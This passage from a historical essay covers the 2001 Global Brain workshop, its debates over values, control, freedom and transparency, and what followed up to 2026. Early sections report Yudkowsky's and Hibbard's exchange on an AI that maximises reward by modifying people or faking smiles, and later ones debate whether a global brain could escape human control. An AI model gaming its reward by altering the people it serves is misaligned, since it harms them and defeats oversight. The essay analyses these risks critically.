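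Yudkowsky's example was a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed its first test, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs came from cloudy days. He acknowledged in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the website LessWrong, that the story might not be true, but his point about the training examples does not depend on it.

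Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree on most classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if rewarded for doing so. He didn't believe anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, so he thought making it more likely was about the best designers could do.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also objected that a powerful AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, even if it classified smiles perfectly. If its goal were agreement instead, it could manufacture things that agreed with it.

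Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it "moot". However, the drug Yudkowsky had described in 2003 was already a way of modifying people.

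Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligent machine would be able to distinguish a person from a picture. That ability would protect people only if the machine's goals depended on it. Even a machine that measured happiness perfectly could change the people it was measuring.

### Spreading control among many people

Other speakers wanted to spread control more widely. Heylighen counted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the global agreements that should supplement self-organisation. In his FAQ, he added that people might sometimes need to intervene in the global brain by changing its standards or algorithms, as governments regulate markets to limit pollution and inequality. He suggested a supranational body that represented all users, like the World Wide Web Consortium. The consortium is a poor example because its members are organisations, including large technology companies,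 and ordinary users do not elect it. The market is also a doubtful model because it gives more weight to people with more money.

In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, an essay published after the workshop, Heylighen (2002) described how transport might serve both individual and collective goals. A travel system would recommend routes to suit each person's budget and preferences, but taxes and subsidies would make polluting routes more expensive, with prices rising further whenever sensors detected more pollution. Travellers could still choose their routes, but someone would have to decide how much time and money cleaner air was worth, which travel data cannot determine.

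Shann Turnbull began with almost the same human limit as Hibbard. In his abstract for the Global Brain Group, he wrote that a person can trust only about 150 others and that an expert can master between 50,000 and 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge. Hibbard wanted machines to exceed such limits, while Turnbull wanted to design organisations around them. Small, partly independent units would make whatever decisions they could, so that less information had to travel between them, and people with contrary characteristics would check each other. His model was the group of cooperatives around Mondragon in Spain. He also suggested that a global brain might establish a world government to sustain life on Earth, a far harder test of the design than running cooperatives around one town.

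Turnbull's units would still need to agree on some things. In *Simulating a Global Brain*, Judge, McLaren and colleagues (2001) explained why this is difficult, using databases at the Union of International Associations, a Brussels body that documents international organisations. The databases listed about 56,000 world problems identified by these organisations and other groups, 32,000 strategies for dealing with them and 3,000 values, with some 800,000 links in all. Judge and his colleagues suggested that the problems might be the "neuroses" of a global brain, or even its "tumours".

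Each entry reflected the strong biases of the groups behind it, and users wanted the information arranged to suit their own biases. But a coalition can act only if its members share a picture of the problem, and that picture is often too simple. Links alone can't produce it. Sometimes one source linked problem A directly to problem D, while others showed that the link ran through B and C, so someone with the right knowledge had to reconcile them. Judge and his colleagues called this "synapse editing". They also built interactive maps to give users a broader view, but these could show only about 2,300 items at once.

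Judge and his colleagues didn't measure how often the organisations' views were incompatible, but their experience is a problem for Heylighen's idea that a global brain would simply adopt humanity's values. Those values may conflict, and a worldwide network wouldn't necessarily integrate them.

Vladimir Mokiy of the Informological Institute in Moscow thought the global brain lacked a "Global Ethics for the Global Brain", a shared worldview with clear principles for how the parts of the system should treat each other. Without it, he warned, the global brain could hold back both individuals and society. He also expected it to generate "illusions" when people gave it tasks beyond its abilities. Both warnings are sensible, but his solution was "informology", his institute's own method of analysis, and he doesn't explain how to measure quantities it relies on, such as the "potency" of the planet.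 If Judge and his colleagues were right, a shared worldview would also be very hard to get.

### What the discussion list feared

Heylighen took most of the questions in his FAQ from discussions on the group's mailing list. One fear was that people would become like the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who have no individual identity. He replied that a global brain needs diversity, because a group whose members all made the same choices would be no smarter than one person. Similarly, an ant colony would starve if every ant kept to the old trails after the food had run out.

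This explains why a global brain would benefit from diversity, but doesn't guarantee that it would preserve any. In Bollen and Heylighen's first experiment, almost every path had ended in the same group of words, which shows that a learning web can narrow people's choices by accident. Heylighen pointed out, however, that web learning would only add to the links an author had chosen, and that each community would shape the pages it used.

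Others feared a high-tech "Big Brother". Heylighen answered that a learning web only needs data on how often people move between pages, not on who they are, and that personal profiles could stay on users' own computers. But this would require a common standard for making data anonymous. He admitted in the FAQ that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting information about their customers. He left this admission out when he repeated his answer in the 2002 essay.

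He also thought that a global brain could not escape human control, because it would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. But elsewhere in the FAQ he argued that those who joined would gain such an advantage that everyone else would have to follow. If so, anyone who left alone would be at a serious disadvantage, and people could shut the system down only by leaving together.

Heylighen's reply to the fear that AI would replace humanity was weaker. He argued that evolution keeps and improves what works, so "something plus brain" will always be greater than "just something". But this isn't a law of evolution or technology. The best chess programs, for example, no longer play better with a human partner.

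### Freedom and transparency

In the 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, Goertzel asked Heylighen whether a global brain would take away people's freedom. Heylighen thought the answer was very simple: "you will get as much (or as little) as you want." People who didn't want to decide could accept the global brain's first recommendation, and others could explore as many options as they liked, as they do with Google's search results. In principle, the global brain could also explain how it ranked the options, so that people could evaluate the ranking and ignore it if they disagreed.

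Goertzel doubted that this would be enough, because nobody has time to become conscious of everything that influences them. He suspected that people would feel just as free under a mature global brain but would actually be less free. People's unconscious minds are already shaped by a fairly chaotic environment, but a well-organised system with its own goals would shape them more deliberately.

Heylighen replied that culture is much less chaotic than it seems. People follow its rules about greetings, spelling and which side of the road to drive on, mostly without thinking. He thought the global brain's influence would be easier to examine than culture's because it would keep a record of the information behind each recommendation. He had been questioning his own assumptions since he was 14, and had little fear of becoming the global brain's "unwitting slave".

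Goertzel pointed out that he and Heylighen had grown up before the global brain became so prominent. He suggested that it might give freedom to the few who wanted it while leading nearly everyone else not to want it. He wasn't sure of this, since the Internet had also helped people with unusual interests find each other, such as speakers of Lojban, an artificial language based on logic. Still, he had found the weak point in Heylighen's answer, because "as much as you want" is reassuring only if the system doesn't also influence how much freedom people want.

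Goertzel and Heylighen agreed more about transparency. Goertzel observed that Google wouldn't explain its rankings because that would reveal its proprietary formulas. Heylighen called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain, because it made it hard to detect whether a company was favouring those who paid and stopped outsiders from improving the algorithms. He preferred the openness of Wikipedia. This concession mattered because his defence of freedom depended on people being able to see why something was recommended.

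Goertzel also raised the idea of "sousveillance", in which ordinary people can watch the governments and companies that watch them. Heylighen thought it was a step in the right direction but admitted that he hadn't thought it through. Hibbard later wrote about transparency as well. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page where he lists his later writings, includes a May 2023 article called "AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent", which *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected.

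## What did the workshop produce, and what followed?

The organisers had hoped to agree on a general definition of the global brain and to start preparing a much larger conference. Heylighen did not mention an agreed definition in the newsletter he wrote afterwards for Principia Cybernetica Web, but he judged the workshop a success despite some logistical problems. He saw "a real enthusiasm for further discussion and collaboration" and concluded that a community was emerging, though he wrote that a lot of work remained to focus people's thinking and integrate their approaches.

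### Did they agree on a definition?

Three weeks after the meeting, George Pór's *Designing for the Emergence of a Global-scale Collective Intelligence* (2001) took Heylighen's definition only as a starting point. Pór, who had spoken on the last day, thought "global nervous system" was a better name for what the web provided, because a nervous system makes intelligence possible but doesn't make an animal intelligent, let alone wise.

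Heylighen's own wording also varied. In the 2001 announcement, the Global Brain Group defined the global brain as the network itself. In *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017) defined it as the "distributed intelligence" that emerges when people and technology interact through the Internet. The difference matters because the network clearly existed in 2001, but the participants disagreed about how intelligent it was.

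Goertzel found the variety useful. In his 2011 interview with Heylighen for H+ Magazine, he recalled that the workshop had played "a critical role" in helping him understand what other researchers meant by a global brain. He didn't say it had changed his own plan. His talk came from his book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which he had sent to the publisher the year before the workshop.

### Papers, recordings and press coverage

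Heylighen listed the other results in the same newsletter. The last column below shows what became of them, as far as later sources record it.

| Output | Situation in summer 2001 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Online for every talk | Still online |
| Full papers or slides | Online for most talks | Several still online, including the paper by Judge and colleagues |
| Mailing list for participants | Already set up | Later sources mention only the older Global Brain list |
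| Web discussion system | Experimental version by Alex Riegler, an assistant editor of Principia Cybernetica | None in the newsletter up to February 2002 |
| Video of the whole workshop | Volunteers were editing it for the web and CD-ROM | No release in the newsletter up to February 2002 |
| Transcript of the discussions | Margeret Heath, one of the volunteers, was preparing it | None in the newsletter up to February 2002 |
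| "Knowledge map" of concepts and issues | Heath planned to base it on the transcript | None in the newsletter up to February 2002 |

The transcript is the most serious gap. The papers show what the speakers had prepared, but only the transcript or the videos could show how they answered each other and whether anyone changed their mind.

Pór wasn't one of the organisers, so his paper gives some independent support to Heylighen's impression that a community was emerging. He rewrote it three times in three weeks and described it as a snapshot of a continuing dialogue with the other researchers. It had also reached people outside the group by late August, when a reader forwarded it to a mailing list archived on the website of Douglas Engelbart, whom the organisers had wanted at their big conference.

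In the paper, Pór called for a large research collaboration, which he named a "learning expedition". Small teams, or "scouting parties", would each investigate one part of the subject online and occasionally meet in person at "base camps". He wanted them to work out how people could design the conditions for collective intelligence without designing the intelligence itself.

One of Pór's questions drew on de Rosnay's argument that parts of society live in "time bubbles" and change at very different speeds. De Rosnay compared them to someone on a high-speed train and someone on a bicycle trying to exchange packages. Pór worried that the faster parts would make demands that the slower ones couldn't meet, and asked what might bind some of the richest and poorest countries into one learning system. He suggested that the organisers of the next G8 summit and of the accompanying social forum could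 design a conference together, online and offline.

Pór also wanted signs by which researchers could tell that a global society was becoming wiser, such as hunger, poverty and violence falling at an increasing rate. Such declines are poor evidence of a global brain, because economic growth or better medicine could also cause them. The newsletter doesn't mention Pór's expedition, and it is unclear whether any of the teams formed.

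In the September–October newsletter, Heylighen reported that *Die Zeit* and *Le Monde* had published articles about "our 'Global Brain' work". He linked to the articles but didn't summarise them, so they may have been about the group's research in general and not the workshop. By the end of the year, he had also given an interview to the online magazine *Nanomagazine*, and Pierre Lévy, a French philosopher known for his work on collective intelligence, had joined the Global Brain Group.

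Work on the learning web also continued. The day after the workshop, Bollen defended his doctoral thesis on the subject in private, before a committee that included Heylighen and Joslyn. He then moved to Old Dominion University in Virginia, where two doctoral students were to help him analyse the log of the Principia Cybernetica server and test new versions of the algorithms. But this research had begun six years before the workshop and would presumably have continued without it.

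### The conference and the special issues

The Silicon Valley conference was still on the agenda for the workshop's final afternoon. After that, it does not appear in the newsletter up to February 2002, and Heylighen did not mention it in the short history of the group he published in 2011. He may have dropped it, postponed it or merged it into something else.

Circumstances had become harder. Goertzel, the intended chair, had lost his company in March. After the attacks of 11 September, the organisers of a Barcelona workshop on "The Intelligent Web" struggled to bring speakers from the United States, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, cancelled. But Heylighen, who spoke in Barcelona in October, did not connect either event with the Silicon Valley plan.

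The publishing plans also changed. Before the workshop, the organisers promised to publish a selection of the papers as a special issue of the journal *Foundations of Science*. Heylighen's newsletter doesn't mention this issue, and he sent his historical review to a different journal. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, an undated draft that cites work from 2002, he described the review as part of a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* that "grew out of" the workshop.

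That journal did publish a special issue on the global brain, but not until 2017, and Heylighen and Lenartowicz put it together after a later conference. It is unclear whether the journal rejected the first special issue, the editors abandoned it, or it took too long. Heylighen (2011) had already published *Conceptions of a Global Brain* in a book about evolution, writing only that the workshop had "in part inspired" the paper. An anthology reprinted it the following year.

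Heylighen used the review to attempt the integration he had found lacking in 2001. He argued that people who compare society to an organism overlook conflict, and so tend to defend the status quo. He also argued that people who want a universal encyclopedia trust too much in planning, and that those who expect a higher consciousness to emerge don't explain how it would happen. He criticised Mayer-Kress, who had spoken in Brussels, for comparing a world population approaching 10 billion with the number of neurons in the brain, which Mayer-Kress put at 10 billion. Heylighen pointed out that the numbers don't match, because the usual estimate was 100 billion neurons.

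Heylighen wanted to replace these metaphors with evolutionary theory and cybernetics. He then had to deal with free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. He had a good answer for knowledge, since people can share it without losing it, and a learning web would collect it from them without extra effort on their part. He relied on conformist pressure for other kinds of cooperation. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority imposes its rules on the minority, and groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete others.

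This second answer works less well for the whole world. A majority can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one, so this theory also needs competition between groups to remove the bad rules. A single global society has no other groups to compete with. Conformist pressure could also reduce the diversity that Heylighen had said a global brain needs.

### Which technologies spread?

In 2011, Goertzel asked Heylighen which technologies were doing most to bring about a global brain. Heylighen chose wikis, recommendation systems and smartphones. He said he had "more or less" forecast the spread of recommendation systems and mobile access in his first paper on the subject, in 1996.

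Heylighen compared the collaborative filtering in recommendation systems, such as Amazon's and YouTube's, to the unconscious strengthening of connections in a brain. Smartphones let people ask questions wherever they were, and those questions could be useful to others. For example, if many people in front of a building asked who had designed it, the city could put up a sign.

He was right that both would spread, but recommendation systems were hardly a prediction by the time of the workshop, since the organisers' announcement had described collaborative filtering as already in use on the web. These systems also differed from the learning web that he and Bollen had tested. Companies kept the data and algorithms to themselves and recommended items on their own sites, while the links between ordinary web pages stayed as their authors had made them.

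Heylighen admitted that he had missed wikis, though they seemed "pretty obvious" in hindsight. The organisers had listed software for group work among the workshop's topics, but not wikis. Wikis work by stigmergy, in which one person's work leaves a trace that prompts others to add to it. A reader sees a gap or mistake in an article and fixes it, and the new version prompts someone else to do the same. Wikipedia began in 2001, the year of the workshop, and by 2010 its English version had over 3 million articles.

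His biggest disappointment was the semantic web, the system of machine-readable labels he had recommended in Brussels. In principle, it would let someone ask "which birds cannot fly?" and get an answer without reading dozens of pages.

Goertzel thought it had failed to take off because authors had little reason to label their pages until many others had done so. Heylighen partly agreed, but also blamed the difficulty of dividing the world into fixed categories. Names and telephone numbers are easy to classify, but occupations keep appearing, merging and disappearing. He suggested combining formal categories with looser tags chosen by users, with each tag weighted by how many people had used it.

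Goertzel suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could add the labels automatically. Large language models have since made much of this work unnecessary, because they can answer questions from ordinary text without people first having to agree on categories.

### The Global Brain Institute

The last item on the workshop's agenda included whether to turn the Global Brain Group into a formal institution, which happened more than ten years later. Heylighen announced in *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, a notice for a November 2011 seminar, that his research group would soon launch a Global Brain Institute at the VUB with money from Yuri Milner, an Internet investor. The blog web3.lu (2013) dates the institute's founding to January 2012. The Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), which housed the institute, called the donation "substantial" but gave no figure.

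The institute clearly continued the Global Brain Group. Heylighen ran both, and he and Lenartowicz wrote that the institute had emerged from the group. Principia Cybernetica's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997), as revised in 2014, describes the institute as "formerly the Global Brain Group". There is much less evidence that the workshop helped create the institute. In the seminar notice, Heylighen credited Milner's money and did not mention the workshop. The institute also grew out of a separate VUB research group on evolution, complexity and cognition.

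In June 2015, the institute held a conference in Vienna on the global brain and the future information society, as one track of a larger summit. The whole summit drew almost 400 people, according to BCSSS, a systems research centre that helped organise it, but this figure doesn't show how many attended the global brain sessions. The institute advertised the event as its "first international conference", which is accurate only if it means the first that the institute itself had organised.

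Three of the sixteen people on the scientific committee (Heylighen, Joslyn and Bollen) had spoken in Brussels. The Global Brain Institute's *Call for papers* repeats two statements from the 2001 announcement almost word for word, one about solving global problems and one about the unforeseeable challenges a global brain would create.

*The Global Brain*, the abstract of Heylighen's Vienna talk, describes a large simulation that the institute was developing. In the simulation, "challenges", meaning problems, questions or opportunities, pass between agents that represent people and devices. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the link that brought it becomes stronger. This rule closely resembles the frequency rule in Heylighen's 1995 experiments with Bollen, except that it rewards benefit and not just use. This is an improvement because people often click on things that turn out to be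 useless, but it requires a way to measure benefit.

Heylighen expected that within a few decades the real system would acquire a "pragmatic version" of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. A simulation of how links strengthen might show how a network gets better at solving problems, but it would not show that the network becomes benevolent unless the programmers had already decided what counts as a benefit and for whom.

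Several Brussels speakers, including Heylighen, Goertzel and Bollen, met again in November 2023 at a conference in Berkeley on Teilhard's noosphere. The non-profit Human Energy initiated the conference, and CLEA helped organise it. Bollen spoke about measuring collective emotions from social media, and Heylighen described conspiracy theories and fake news as "pathologies" of the noosphere.

### The organisations in 2026

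In January 2026, Heylighen wrote in his CLEA website profile, *Francis Heylighen*, that the Principia Cybernetica Project had been "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death. The project's website still hosts the workshop's pages.

It is less clear whether the Global Brain Institute is still active. Heylighen (2019) still called himself its director in *Francis Heylighen*, an earlier version of his home page, but he left the institute out of the 2026 profile. The newest publication on CLEA's page about the institute dates from 2020. But Clément Vidal, a VUB researcher, still listed it among his affiliations in 2023 or later, and the World Economic Forum's profile of the university, *Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, still included it in August 2026. The institute may therefore be largely inactive, though there is no sign that anyone formally closed it.

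CLEA itself is active. It merged with another VUB centre in 2024, and Heylighen became research director of the combined group. CLEA's *Latest events* for October 2026 include a seminar by Vidal on the "planetary cooperation barrier", his name for the obstacles that keep the Earth's natural and human systems from joining into one cooperative whole. He considers planetary governance a design problem that people can solve with enforceable agreements, and cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as one precedent.
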